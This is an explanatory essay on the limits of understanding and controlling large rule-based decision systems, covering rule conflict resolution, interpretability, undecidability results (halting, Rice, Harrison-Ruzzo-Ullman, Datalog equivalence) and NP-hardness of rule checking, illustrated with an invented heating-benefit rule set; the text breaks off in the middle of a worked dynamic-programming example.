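# How far people can understand and control large rule-based decision systems

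## Rule-based decision systems and what it means to understand and control them

A rule-based system is a computer program that decides cases by applying explicit if-then rules that people wrote. Benefits offices use such programs to check eligibility, network administrators to filter traffic, and shops to calculate discounts. The design became popular in the 1970s and 1980s as expert systems, whose builders tried to write a specialist's knowledge down as a long list of rules. *Rules in Production Systems* (Brachman and Levesque, 2005) describes two famous examples. MYCIN, from Stanford University, helped physicians treat bacterial infections and had about 500 rules for recognising about 100 causes. XCON, which the computer maker DEC used to configure its early Vax machines, had nearly 10,000 rules.

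Brachman and Levesque also list the advantages that people claimed for the design: each rule acts independently of the others, control is fine-grained, and anyone can recast a rule in English to explain what the program did. A learned model, such as a neural network, lacks such obvious advantages because its decision procedure comes from fitting to data, not from a person writing it. Many people therefore believe that rules leave people in charge. That is easier to believe of a single page of rules than of a system as large as XCON.

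### Facts, rules and the engine

The program keeps the facts of the current case, such as age and income, in a working memory. The full set of rules is called the rule base. A third part, the inference engine, applies the rules to the facts in what Brachman and Levesque describe as a repeating cycle. The engine finds every rule whose conditions the facts satisfy, selects which of these will "fire", and carries out their actions, which usually add, change or remove facts. The updated facts may satisfy further rules, so the cycle repeats until no rule fires.

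Working from facts to conclusions in this way is called forward chaining. In backward chaining, the engine starts from a possible conclusion, finds a rule that would establish it, and then tries to establish that rule's conditions, prompting the user for any missing facts.

Several rules often apply at once, so the engine needs a policy for choosing among them, which programmers call conflict resolution. It can take the first rule in the list, the most specific rule (so that a rule about penguins overrides a rule about birds), or the rule that matches the newest facts. OPS5, an early rule language, applied several policies in order. It discarded rules that had already fired on the same facts, ranked the rest by how recent their facts were, broke ties by number of conditions, and chose arbitrarily among any rules still tied.

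### Four rules, worked by hand

Take an invented heating supplement with these rules:

1. Age rule: if the applicant is 66 or older, record "pensioner".
2. Award rule: if the applicant is a pensioner and has a weekly income below £250, pay the supplement.
3. Savings rule: if the applicant has savings above £16,000, refuse.
4. Income rule: if the applicant has a weekly income of £250 or more, refuse.

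The engine fires the highest rule on the list that applies and has not yet fired, and it stops once it has paid or refused. Ada is 70 and has an income of £200 a week and £20,000 in the bank. On the first cycle, the age rule and the savings rule both apply. The age rule is higher, so it fires and records Ada as a pensioner. On the second cycle, the award rule and the savings rule both apply. The award rule is higher, so it fires and Ada gets the money.

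If we swap the order of the award rule and the savings rule without changing their wording, the first cycle runs as before. In the second cycle, the savings rule is above the award rule, so the program refuses her.

The swap changes the decision only for pensioners with a low income and large savings, so a tester who tries a handful of ordinary applicants will probably not notice it. The underlying problem is clearer with backward chaining. If the goal is "pay", the engine establishes it from Ada's age and income without checking her savings. If the goal is "refuse", the engine establishes that too, using the savings rule. The four rules logically support both decisions, and only the engine's policy determines which one it makes, so the rules do not act independently.

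Other engines have other policies. CLIPS's *Conflict Resolution Strategies*, part of the guide to a free tool for building expert systems, lists seven. The default, "depth", puts newly triggered rules on top of the pile when priorities are equal. Suppose Ada's four rules run under it, and the clerk types in all her facts before the run. If the clerk enters her savings before her age, the age rule lands on top and fires, which puts the award rule above the savings rule, and Ada gets paid. If the clerk enters her age first, the savings rule lands on top and the program refuses her. Under the "breadth" strategy, which puts newly triggered rules at the bottom, the program refuses her in either case. The result therefore depends on the strategy and the order of entry, which no one could learn by reading the rules.

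In commercial products, the result can also depend on how the system handles multiple matching rules. Red Hat's *Hit policies for guided decision tables* includes a table of cinema discounts, with 10% each for senior citizens, students and the military. A customer who qualifies for all three gets 30% off if the policy applies every matching row, but only 10% if it stops at the first match.

Engineers know about the problem and have advice on it. The CLIPS guide advises programmers not to depend on the arbitrary order used when priority and strategy leave a tie, and Red Hat's *Default Conflict Resolution Strategies* recommends writing rules that don't rely on any firing order. Decision Model and Notation, a published standard for decision tables, makes non-overlapping rows the default. According to the standard's text, as reproduced in a JBoss mailing list message, "first match wins" tables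 are still common but are discouraged because their meaning depends on row order, which makes them hard to validate by hand. *First (and priority) hit policy are unpredictable with partial input*, an issue Wijngaard raised with the body that maintains the standard, describes a further difficulty. When some inputs are still missing, a lower row can produce an answer before a higher row has the data it needs.

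Rule writers can therefore avoid order-dependence. In the heating supplement, they could add "and has savings of £16,000 or less" to the award rule so that it no longer overlaps with the savings rule. But the award rule would then have to repeat the savings limit, and they would have to amend it again for every exception that anyone adds later.

### Understanding a decision, a system, and a rule's purpose

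After the swap, a reader of the log of fired rules can see that Ada was refused because she has more than £16,000. Knowing why the system decided one case as it did is local understanding. Global understanding is knowing what the system would decide in every possible case. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) make a similar distinction in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, but their definition of global understanding requires knowing only the general patterns. Their example of local understanding is knowing why a particular loan application was turned down. They suggest that people need local understanding to justify a decision, and global understanding for purposes such as detecting bias.

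Someone can have one without the other. For example, a 40-year-old with £200 a week and £5,000 in savings satisfies none of the four rules, so the program stops without deciding anything, and Ada's log does not show this.

Even local understanding is less reliable than it seems, because an accurate explanation of one decision may not show what would change it. Ben is 70, with an income of £300 a week and £20,000 in savings. The system applies its savings rule before its income rule, so the letter refusing his application cites only his savings. He gives half of them to his daughter, applies again, and is refused under the income rule. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose testing explanations by showing a person an explanation, an input and an output, and asking what would have to change to get a different output. Ben's letter was accurate but would have failed this test, because it didn't mention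 that his income also disqualified him.

*Rule Generation for Classification* (2021), which covers rules that an algorithm derives from data, ties global interpretation to the total number of rules and local interpretation to the average number that apply to one case. By these measures, a caseworker could easily understand individual decisions in a system of 10,000 rules if only six applied to any given file, even if the system as a whole were too large for anyone to understand. Global questions are not always harder than local ones, however. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) compares how much computation different explanations need. For decision trees (flowcharts of yes-or-no tests), the smallest set of inputs that is enough to determine the decision is easier to compute for all cases together than for a single case.

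A person can know everything else about a rule without knowing why it exists. The £16,000 limit might come from a statute, a budget negotiation, or a workaround for bad data in an old file. The program behaves the same way in each case. A maintainer who wants to delete the limit needs to know where it came from, but can't learn this from the text of the rule.

### Stepping through a model and explaining its parts

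In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguishes two properties that people tend to conflate when they call a model transparent. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the input and work through every calculation that leads to the output in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might select patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. Lipton also notes that a tree's total size can grow much faster than the path any one case takes through it, so there may be two kinds of simulatability, one for the whole tree and one for a single path. This is similar to the difference between understanding a whole rule system and understanding the part a caseworker sees.

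Lipton concludes that rule-based systems are not intrinsically interpretable, and that an unwieldy rule list could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Strictly, this remark is about stepping through the rules. In Lipton's account, unreadable inputs undermine decomposability, regardless of length. A rule such as "if FLAG_17 equals 2, set code K" is short, but a reader can't tell what it means. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) goes further and treats size as a threat to both simulatability and decomposability. As a rule set grows, people first have to break it into chunks to analyse it. Later, when the rules have also become complicated, they need mathematical tools to inspect its behaviour. A large rule list may therefore be neither simulatable nor decomposable. However, the survey classifies rule sets that algorithms learned from data, and it gives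 no number of rules at which either property is lost, so its classification is based on reasoning rather than measurement.

Later work still uses Lipton's scheme. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) repeats the point that a person cannot work out a decision by thought alone if there are enough rules, even simple ones. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts models by his categories and keeps its standard decision trees simulatable by capping their depth. A benefits agency cannot cap the number of conditions in its rules, because the legislature decides how many there are.

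### Three senses of control

Control also covers several abilities. Foresight means predicting behaviour before use, as when a driver works out from a parking sign, before leaving the car, whether a fine will follow. Correction means changing a rule so that the change has only the intended effect. An office manager who edits the spam filter to let a supplier's invoices through wants it to keep blocking junk. Override means stopping or replacing a decision, as a shop supervisor does when the till has the wrong price and she sells the item at the shelf price.

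A person can have one of these abilities without the others. An appeals officer who has the authority and some reason to think Ada's refusal was wrong can override it without knowing anything about the rule base. Correcting the rules requires much more knowledge. Moving the award rule back above the savings rule gets Ada her money, but it also pays every other pensioner with a low income and large savings. Whether that is a repair or a new mistake depends on what the savings rule was for. Foreseeing the outcome in Ada's case requires knowing the rules, the engine's policy and, under the CLIPS default, even the order in which a clerk fills in the form.

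Lipton touches on override when he discusses European rules under which people could contest automated decisions. He argues that an explanation is useful for contesting a decision only if it makes claims that could turn out to be false and the decision can be changed if they do.

### What "large" means, and the claim itself

A rule base can be large in its number of rules, cases or authors, or in the number of years it is used. As rules are added, the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of rules. Four rules form 6 pairs, MYCIN's 500 form 124,750, and 10,000 form almost 50 million. Most of those pairs will never apply to the same case, but somebody has to establish which ones do. The number of cases also matters, because a pilot with a hundred applicants may contain nobody in Ada's position, while a national scheme will contain thousands. With more authors, the person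 who wrote the award rule may never have seen the savings rule. Over the years, the people who knew why the limit was £16,000 also retire.

The belief that rules keep people in charge has a strong form, that people can fully understand and control a rule-based system, and a weak form, that they can understand and control it better than they could a learned model. In *Le Nozze di Giustizia*, an introduction to logic for lawyers, Joosten and Montoya García (2024) come close to the strong form. They argue that full transparency requires formal methods (mathematical proofs about programs), which they take to be available only for rules. They attach several caveats, and they concede in a footnote that no theoretical framework yet exists for judging whether rules allow more control.

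A single important question that nobody can answer about a working rule base would refute the strong form. The weak form compares rule bases with learned models, so it needs evidence about both, and it could easily hold for correction but fail for foresight.

Three technical terms recur in arguments over the strong form. A yes-or-no question is *undecidable* if no program gives the right answer on every input, and logicians have proved that some quite basic questions about programs are undecidable. A problem is *intractable* if it can be solved in principle but every known method takes an infeasible amount of time or memory as the inputs grow. A system's behaviour is *emergent* if it is not apparent from reading the system's rules one by one.

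## Proofs that some questions about rules have no general answer

The best-known undecidable question is whether a program will ever stop. It matters even for routine office software, such as Joosten and Montoya García's example of a program that calculates a citizen's tax from a file of earnings. Anyone who fully understood that program would at least know that it stops and produces a figure for every file.

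It is easy to tell whether some programs will stop. A program that takes a whole number and keeps subtracting 1 until it reaches 0 will stop whatever the number was. One that only keeps adding 1 will run forever. Another program halves its number when the number is even, triples it and adds 1 when it is odd, and stops at 1. Starting from 3, it goes to 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. It has stopped for every starting number that anyone has tried, including very large ones. But when Joosten and Montoya García wrote in 2024, nobody had proved that it always would, even though a person can work through any of its steps by hand.

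### The halting theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can answer this question correctly for all programs and inputs. His own version was about whether a machine would ever print a given symbol, but the two are equivalent. The proof uses the fact that a program is itself a piece of text, so one program can take another's text as its input, or even its own. It starts by supposing that the impossible program exists:

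1. Suppose someone has written a program called Checker. Its user supplies the text of any program and an input for that program. Checker always finishes, and its output is "stops" or "runs forever", whichever is true.
2. Use Checker to build another program, Contrary, which takes the text of a program as its only input. Contrary runs Checker to find out what that program would do with its own text as input.
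3. Contrary then does the opposite. If Checker's output is "runs forever", Contrary stops. If the output is "stops", Contrary starts adding 1 to a number and never finishes.
4. Give Contrary its own text. If it stops, Checker's output must have been "runs forever", which was wrong. If it runs forever, Checker's output must have been "stops", which was also wrong.

Checker is wrong in both cases, which contradicts our assumption that it is always right. Anyone who had Checker could write Contrary by adding a few lines, so a Checker that is always right cannot exist.

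The proof holds regardless of the computer's speed or the programmer's skill. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, prove a version for tools in which a learned model suggests what to try and a conventional program checks each suggestion. A better model finds more of the answers within a given number of attempts. But if the underlying question is undecidable, a tool that stops after a set number of attempts will still miss an existing answer in infinitely many cases.

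Running a program can show that it stops, but never that it doesn't. If it stops after an hour, the log of that hour is the proof. If it is still running after a year, it might stop tomorrow. Kang and Kim apply the same asymmetry to security: one successful break-in proves that a system is unsafe, while a long list of failed attempts doesn't prove that it is safe. (The symbols in their title are logicians' labels for these two kinds of statement. A Σ₁ statement claims that an example exists, and a Π₁ statement can claim that there is none.)

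### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a more general version of the halting theorem. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes it as extending Turing's result to any sufficiently complex property of programs. More exactly, it covers every property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. No program can correctly determine, for all programs, which ones have such a property.

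Suppose an auditor of the heating supplement wants a tool that can examine any benefits program and determine whether it would ever pay someone with more than £16,000 in savings. For any program P, someone could write a benefits program that runs P, ignores its output, and then pays every applicant. This benefits program pays everyone, including people with more than £16,000, if P stops, and pays nobody if P runs forever. The auditor's tool could therefore be used to determine whether P stops. Since P can be any program, the tool can't exist, because it would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

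Rice's theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it has more than 500 rules or mentions savings anywhere, which anyone can answer by reading the program. It also doesn't cover questions about how a program runs. Some of these are easy. For example, we can find out whether a program stops within 1,000 steps on a given input by running it for 1,000 steps. Others are as hard as the halting problem. Kang and Kim ask whether a program can ever escape from the enclosure in which it runs. Because this question is about the run rather than the output, they prove separately that it is undecidable, using the same trick of running an arbitrary program first.

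### How little a rule language needs

Both theorems are about languages in which a programmer can write any program. A benefits agency's rule language might be too simple for the theorems to apply. Logicians test this with the Turing machine, an idealised computer with an endless tape of cells, each holding one symbol. The machine reads one cell at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Its instructions have the form "in state A, on a 1, write 0, move right and switch to state B". It can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can, so a rule language that can imitate every Turing machine has an undecidable halting problem.

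In the 1940s the logician Emil Post studied rules that only replace one string of letters with another. Such rules can reproduce the steps of the machine described above. Suppose the tape holds 1, 1, 0 and the machine is in state A, looking at the middle cell. We can write this as 1A10, with the state's letter just before the cell being read. The instruction above becomes the rule "replace A1 with 0B", which turns 1A10 into 10B0. The other instructions translate similarly, with extra rules to add blank cells at the ends. The letter for the halting state appears in the string only if the machine halts, so no program can decide, for every set of replacement rules and every starting string, whether a given letter will ever appear.

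Post's rules have no arithmetic and no explicit command to repeat, but they can imitate a Turing machine when applied repeatedly to a string that can grow. The term "production rule" in expert systems comes from his work. Engines like OPS5, whose rules add and remove facts, can imitate a Turing machine in a similar way if their working memory can grow without limit. The heating supplement's rules can't, because the only fact they ever add is "pensioner".

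Rules can also reach this level without anyone intending it. *Magic: The Gathering* is a trading card game about magical combat, with over 20,000 different cards. *Magic: The Gathering Is Turing Complete* (Churchill, Biderman and Herrick, 2019) describes a Turing machine built within the game. Each cell of the machine's tape is a creature. The creature's type stands for the cell's symbol, so an Aetherborn is symbol 1 and a Sliver is symbol 18. Its toughness, a number that determines how much damage it can take, shows how far it is from the cell the machine is reading. The creature in that cell has a toughness of 2, its neighbours have 3, and so on outwards. Green creatures are on the left and white ones are on the right.

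The instructions come from the card Rotlung Reanimator, which creates a black Zombie whenever a Cleric dies. Other cards let players change words on a card. After three changes, one copy of Rotlung Reanimator creates a white Sliver whenever an Aetherborn dies, which encodes the instruction "on symbol 1, write symbol 18 and move left". On her turn, a player called Alice has to cast a spell that reduces every creature's toughness by 2. The spell kills only the creature in the cell being read, and the matching card puts a new creature in its place. More compulsory spells then raise or lower the toughness of the other creatures, which shifts the tape. Thirty-six altered cards are enough for a universal machine, which can run any program written on its tape.

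Alice gets a blue creature and wins if the machine halts, and the game is a draw if it never does. Neither player has any choices left by then, so the result is undecidable even with no decisions left to make. Churchill and colleagues give a tournament-legal deck of 60 cards that can set this up on the first turn, given the right draw. They conjecture that a program can always work out the next position from the current position and a legal move, but they saw no way to prove it except by going through every card. *Magic: the Gathering is as Hard as Arithmetic* (2020) extends the construction so that players can enter numbers on the tape as they play, and *Riftbound is Turing Complete* (2026) claims Turing completeness for another card game.

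The result shows that the rules permit a game that no general method can predict. Producing one took a carefully arranged table, very different from those in ordinary games. But each card is short and readable, and the computing power appears only when the cards act together.

### Can this user ever gain that right?

The rules that decide who may open which file on a shared computer have the same problem. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models them as a table with a row for each user and a column for each object, such as a file. Each box lists the user's rights over the object, such as "own" or "read". Commands change the table. For example, if Sam owns a file, he can use a command to give Joe the right to read it. A command checks that certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out a fixed list of operations, each of which adds or deletes a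 right, or creates or destroys a user or an object. Commands contain no loops or arithmetic and can't check that a right is absent.

The question is whether a system is "safe" for a particular right, which Harrison and colleagues define to mean that no sequence of commands could put that right in a box that didn't contain it. They considered it a minimum requirement that Sam have what we earlier called foresight, so that before he gives a right away, he can tell whether it might spread to people he doesn't trust. He has to leave himself and anyone else he trusts out of the table first, because otherwise the answer is trivially yes.

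In the proof, each user represents one cell of a Turing machine's tape. The first user owns the second, the second owns the third, and so on, which puts the cells in order. Each user has a right over itself that represents the symbol in its cell. The user whose cell the machine is reading has one more right over itself, which represents the machine's state.

For example, four users might hold the symbols W, X, Y and Z, with the machine in state q and reading the second user's symbol. An instruction such as "in state q, on X, write Y, move left and switch to state p" becomes a command. The command checks that the first user owns the second and that the second has the rights q and X. It then deletes those two rights, gives Y to the second user and gives p to the first. When the machine reaches the end of the tape, another command creates a new user to serve as the next cell. At most one command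 can take effect at any time, so the table follows the machine step by step. The right that stands for the halting state appears only if the machine halts, so a program that could decide safety for every system would solve the halting problem.

Even an administrator with only one set of commands to worry about may have no general way to check safety for every starting table. Harrison and colleagues use a universal machine to show that there is a single fixed set of commands for which no program can do this.

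In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found two errors in the 1976 paper, but this theorem still holds. They also object to that paper's definition of a leak, which counts a right that someone deletes and then restores. Under their more intuitive definition, which counts only rights that were missing at the start, safety is also undecidable.

Safety becomes decidable if each command may perform only one operation. Harrison and colleagues argued that the shortest route to a leak then has a limited length, so a program can try every route up to that length. Their argument mistakenly ignored deletions, and Tripunitara and Li corrected it. The restriction is severe, because even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations. Harrison and colleagues called such systems "not terribly realistic".

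Forbidding the creation of users and objects also makes safety decidable, because the table then has only finitely many possible contents. Forbidding deletion does not make it decidable, according to Purdue University's lecture notes *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*. Other exceptions are more useful. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* says that, also in 1976, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system in which checking safety takes time proportional to the system's size.

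Researchers are still studying this question for current designs. *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (Tan, Davies and colleagues, 2025) examines a newer American standard for access rules. It assumes a finite set of possible users and files and one operation per command. Safety is decidable under these assumptions, but checking it can take a lot of computation in the worst case. For unrestricted systems, *Towards a Uniform Framework for Dynamic Analysis of Access Control Models* (2017) describes programs that search for leaks by informed guesswork. Any leak they find is real, but if they find none, there may still be one.

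### Did the amendment change anything?

Rules that always stop can still be undecidable in another way. Datalog is a database language of if-then rules. Suppose a benefits agency investigates groups of claimants by means of two Datalog rules:

- X is linked to Y if they have shared an address.
- X is linked to Z if X is linked to Y, and Y and Z have shared an address.

The second rule uses its own conclusion as a condition, which programmers call recursion. It still can't run forever, because Datalog rules only add facts about people who are already in the database. With 1,000 claimants there are at most a million facts of the form "X is linked to Y", so the engine eventually has no new ones to add and stops.

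Now suppose a maintainer rewrites the second rule as "X is linked to Z if X is linked to Y, and Y is linked to Z" and wants to know whether the new version always gives the same results. It does, because both versions link exactly the people connected by a chain of shared addresses. She can work this out by thinking about these particular rules, but no program can determine, for every pair of recursive Datalog programs, whether the two always give the same results.

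*On relating CTL to Datalog* gives the standard definitions. One program is contained in another if, for every database, the second gives every answer that the first gives. Two programs are equivalent if each is contained in the other. According to *Query Containment for Highly Expressive Datalog Fragments* (2014), containment is undecidable for Datalog as a whole. Equivalence is also undecidable because, as *Eliminating Recursion from Monadic Datalog Programs on Trees* (2015) notes, a question about containment can be turned into one about equivalence. Program A is contained in program B exactly when a program that gives the answers of both is equivalent to B.

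The difficulty is that there are infinitely many possible databases. On any one database both programs stop, and the maintainer can compare their answers. By trying larger and larger databases, she will eventually find a difference if one exists, but if none exists, she can test forever without confirming that. Saved test cases likewise show only that an amendment did not change the results in those cases.

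Most amendments are meant to change some cases, so the maintainer wants to know whether all the other cases stay the same. In general, this is no easier to decide than whether an amendment changes nothing, which is the special case with no intended changes. Checking that the other cases stay the same falls under correction, one of the three senses of control.

A maintainer can sometimes show that an amendment is harmless by testing for a stricter kind of equivalence. *Semantical Characterizations and Complexity of Equivalences in Answer Set Programming* distinguishes two kinds for *answer set programming*, which uses Datalog-like rules that can also have exceptions. It is undecidable in general whether two programs stay interchangeable whatever facts are added, but it is decidable whether they stay interchangeable whatever further rules are added. If the original and amended programs pass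 this stricter test, the amendment is harmless, but if they fail, it may still be harmless. Languages without recursion avoid the problem altogether, but they can express less.

Many expert-system engines let rules delete facts. A program with such rules is no longer certain to stop, and no general method can decide whether it will stop on every input. *Win-Move is Coordination-Free (Sometimes)* (2013) proves this by combining two Datalog programs with a switch. One extra rule turns the switch on if the first program gives an answer that the second doesn't, and another turns it off whenever it is on. If there is such an answer, the switch flips forever. Deciding whether the combined program stops on every input would therefore mean deciding whether the second program always gives every answer the first does (containment), which is impossible in general.

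### From the theorems to loss of control

An undecidability theorem rules out a single method that works for every case in a class. That doesn't imply that nobody can fully understand or control a rule-based system, though Brcic and Yampolskiy come close to claiming this when they conclude that impossibility results of this kind "deny 100%-guarantees for security". None of these theorems identifies an unanswerable question about a rule base in actual use, so they don't refute the strong form of the claim that rules keep people in charge.

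No general test for halting exists, but Joosten and Montoya García point out that someone may well prove that their tax program halts on a given file. If the program deals with one entry at a time and never adds entries, the number remaining falls at every step and must reach zero. Harrison and colleagues likewise stressed that their theorem doesn't rule out proving a particular system safe. They compared this with the grammars of programming languages. No program can tell for every grammar whether some sentence has two readings, but designers have a test that shows that many useful grammars have no such sentence, and most programming languages pass it.

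Tripunitara and Li give an example of such a proof. Alice owns a file that nobody has the right to read, and the only command that grants "read" requires the giver to have it already. Nobody will therefore ever have "read", however many users and files the system creates. Kang and Kim describe the general method, which is to find a property that is true at the start, that no single step can destroy, and that rules out the bad outcome. In Alice's system, the property is that nobody has "read". Checking that the property meets these three conditions is short, and it covers an infinite number of possible runs.

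This rebuts the sweeping conclusion, but it doesn't guarantee a proof for any particular system. Kang and Kim point out that some safe programs have no proof of safety within a given mathematical theory, and that no rule determines when to stop searching for one. Even a single short program can be hard to analyze. Theorems about whole classes of programs don't apply to the tripling-and-halving program, yet people were unable to settle how it behaves. Kang and Kim recommend designing a system from the start so that its safety can be proved. That is much harder for a benefits agency that inherits thousands of rules and has to amend them every year.

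A proof is also only as reliable as the program that checks it and the description of the system it is based on. Kang and Kim report that version 4.34.0 of Lean, a widely used proof checker, fixed three bugs that affected its soundness. In this respect Brcic and Yampolskiy have a point about absolute guarantees, but the reason is ordinary human error rather than undecidability.

Another objection is that real computers have finite memory, whereas a Turing machine's tape never runs out. A computer with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ possible states. If it returns to an earlier state without receiving new input, it will repeat itself forever, so an observer could find out whether it stops by waiting until it either stops or returns to an earlier state. Kang and Kim accept that the halting theorem doesn't strictly apply to real machines, but they reply that nobody could carry out this check.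 Even 400 bits, enough to store about 50 letters, allow more states than there are particles in the visible universe. Harrison and colleagues make a similar point about access rights, where a limit on the number of users makes safety decidable but not easy to decide. The objection is correct, so for real machines the case for loss of control has to rest on how much computation it takes to find the answer.

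Many rule bases also have no loops. The heating supplement's engine fires each rule at most once, so it stops within four cycles. Its maintainer can also answer questions about the whole rule base, because the rules depend on only three yes-or-no tests, of age, income and savings. Eight test cases therefore cover every kind of applicant. They would show the effect of the swap and which applicants the rules leave undecided. Undecidability is no obstacle for rules like these, which make simple comparisons and have no loops. It becomes relevant when a scheme has to follow chains of unknown length, such as companies that own other companies.

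People can override a system without knowing these answers. For example, an office can set its computer to stop any calculation that takes longer than a minute and send the file to a caseworker, without learning whether the calculation would have finished.

Joosten and Montoya García think undecidable and infeasible problems rarely show up in practice. If a program keeps getting stuck, its users complain and the engineers find another approach, possibly by ignoring part of the specification. If it rarely gets stuck, the user restarts it and the problem usually goes away. They worry about the rare case, which can go unnoticed in development and testing and then appear when a failure does serious harm. They see this as another reason to use formal methods.

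This account of programs that freeze is plausible, though the engineers offer no incident counts to support it. It fits the other questions less well. When an amendment changes decisions that its author meant to leave alone, or a sequence of commands gives a stranger access to a file, the program keeps running and nobody has a reason to restart it. The engineers' remedy also has a drawback. If they ignore part of a specification to stop a benefits program from getting stuck, and that part came from a statute, the program no longer applies the law as written.

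## Proofs about how much computing the answerable questions need

Eight test cases were enough for the heating supplement because its rules depend on only three yes-or-no conditions. Each additional independent condition doubles the number of cases. With 30 conditions there are about 1.07 billion cases, which a computer that checks a billion cases a second can finish in about a second. With 60 conditions, the same computer would take about 36 years. The question is still decidable because the check is certain to finish, but 36 years is too long for a benefits agency to wait.

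A computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more conditions in the same time, because each added condition doubles the work and ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. This is exponential growth. Growth is polynomial if the number of steps is at most proportional to a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square. Comparing every rule with every other rule takes polynomial time, since doubling the number of rules only about quadruples the number of pairs. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time. This is a rough guide, because a method whose steps grew with the fiftieth power of the input's size would be useless in practice.

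The number of combinations doubles with each added condition only if the conditions are independent. Thirty unrelated yes-or-no questions about health, housing and family produce about a billion combinations, but thirty thresholds on the same income figure divide applicants into only 31 bands, because anyone who earns under £100 also earns under £200.

### One case and all cases

Deciding one case is usually cheap. If an engine tests 10,000 rules with six conditions each, it makes 60,000 comparisons per cycle, which takes a small fraction of a second. (Finding a short explanation of the decision can take far more work than making it.)

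*Model-checking in the Foundations of Algorithmic Law* (Müller and Joosten, 2023) separates checking whether a case is legal from two other questions about a law. Its example is the European limits on truck drivers' hours, where a case is a minute-by-minute recording of driving, resting and other work. A two-month recording covers 87,840 minutes, and a program can check whether it is legal. The second question is whether any legal recording exists, meaning whether anyone can comply. The third is which legal continuation of a driver's recording would let her drive the most next week. The last two questions are about all possible recordings, and the number of possible recordings for a single week has 4,810 digits. The computing needed also depends on how the formal rules are written. In one standard logic, a straightforward version of a single driving-time article has more than 10²⁷⁸⁴ alternatives.

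People who maintain rule bases mostly need to answer questions about all cases, such as whether two rules ever give the same applicant opposite decisions, whether a rule is redundant (deleting it would change no decision), and whether every applicant gets a decision.

Deciding a single case usually takes little computing, but there are exceptions. Suppose an anti-fraud rule flags any claimant who belongs to a group of ten people, each of whom has shared an address with all the others. Among 1,000 claimants there are about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten. A program can skip most of them, but Müller and Joosten point out that matching patterns like this against a database is intractable in the worst case, and probably stays so even when the pattern is much smaller than the database.

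### NP and NP-hardness

Suppose a maintainer suspects that two rules conflict. Finding an applicant who must be paid under one rule and refused under the other may take a long time. But once such an applicant's file is found, anyone can quickly confirm the conflict by running the rules on it. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions like this one, where every yes answer has a short piece of evidence that a program can check in polynomial time.

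A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial method for solving it would provide one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial method for any NP-hard problem or proved that none exists. This is the open question of whether P equals NP, where P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a program can answer in polynomial time. Most computer scientists expect P and NP to differ, and what follows assumes they do.

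As with break-ins, one applicant is enough to prove that two rules conflict. Maintainers usually hope that the rules never conflict, and no single example can prove that.

### Turning a rule conflict into a satisfiability problem

The standard NP-complete problem is satisfiability, or SAT. The input is a list of requirements on some yes-or-no conditions, and each requirement is met if at least one of its options holds. The problem is to decide whether any combination of yeses and noes meets every requirement. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that every problem in NP can be translated into this form.

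The translation is short for the heating supplement. The award rule and the savings rule conflict if some applicant meets three requirements: she is a pensioner, has a low income, and has large savings. Ada meets all three. If the rule writers repeat the savings limit in the award rule, they add a fourth requirement that contradicts the third, so no applicant can trigger both rules.

This shows that a program for satisfiability can find conflicts. To show that finding conflicts is NP-hard, we need a translation in the other direction. Take any satisfiability problem, such as these requirements on an applicant:

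- She rents her home or has a disability.
- She does not rent her home or lives alone.
- She has no disability or does not live alone.

Each option then becomes one rule. The first requirement gives two rules, "if the applicant rents, record 'first met'" and "if the applicant has a disability, record 'first met'", and the other two requirements give four more. A seventh rule pays anyone with all three records, and an eighth refuses anyone who applies late. The seventh and eighth rules conflict exactly when some applicant can meet all three requirements. Here they do conflict, because a late applicant who rents, lives alone and has no disability meets all three. The same construction turns any satisfiability problem into a rule base of about the same size, so a fast conflict checker for all rule bases would also solve satisfiability problems quickly.

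Each of these rules is as simple as the ones in the heating supplement. The difficulty comes from rules that use the conclusions of other rules. If no rule does that, and each rule is a list of independent yes-or-no conditions joined by "and", two rules overlap unless one list contains a condition and the other contains its opposite. A program can quickly check all 50 million pairs in a base of 10,000 rules.

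Redundancy is hard to detect even for such simple rules, because several rules together can make another redundant. Suppose one rule refuses owners of a second home who are under 66, and another refuses owners of a second home who are 66 or older. A rule that refuses all owners of a second home is then redundant, although neither of the others covers it alone. Checking for such redundancy in general, or checking that every applicant gets a decision, is as hard as proving that a satisfiability problem has no solution.

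For a rule base without loops, checking whether an amendment changed anything it shouldn't have is also a satisfiability problem. A program looks for an applicant outside the group the amendment was meant for who gets different decisions from the old and new rules. If such an applicant exists, the program supplies an example, which for the swap of the award rule and the savings rule would be somebody like Ada. For recursive Datalog programs, no general method can decide whether an amendment had unintended effects.

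### Dividing a thousand household items

Joosten and Montoya García illustrate an infeasible problem with an imaginary divorce law. It requires the couple to value each item they own in euros, and then to divide the items so that the two shares differ in value as little as possible. Although they observe that the law looks perfectly decent, 1,000 items can be divided in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, a number with 302 digits. They conclude that an official could never check that the computer had found the fairest division.

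The problem is NP-hard when the values can be any whole numbers. But if the 1,000 items are each worth a whole number of euros and total a million euros, a computer can find the best division within seconds. It can do this with dynamic programming, which solves a problem by building up a table of answers to smaller ones.

The method keeps a list of the total values that one share could have. Say there are only four items, worth €8, €7, €6 and €5. Together they are worth €26, so the smaller share is worth at most €13, and we can ignore any higher total.

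1. Before we consider any items, the only possible total is 0.
2. With the €8 item, the possible totals are 0 and 8.
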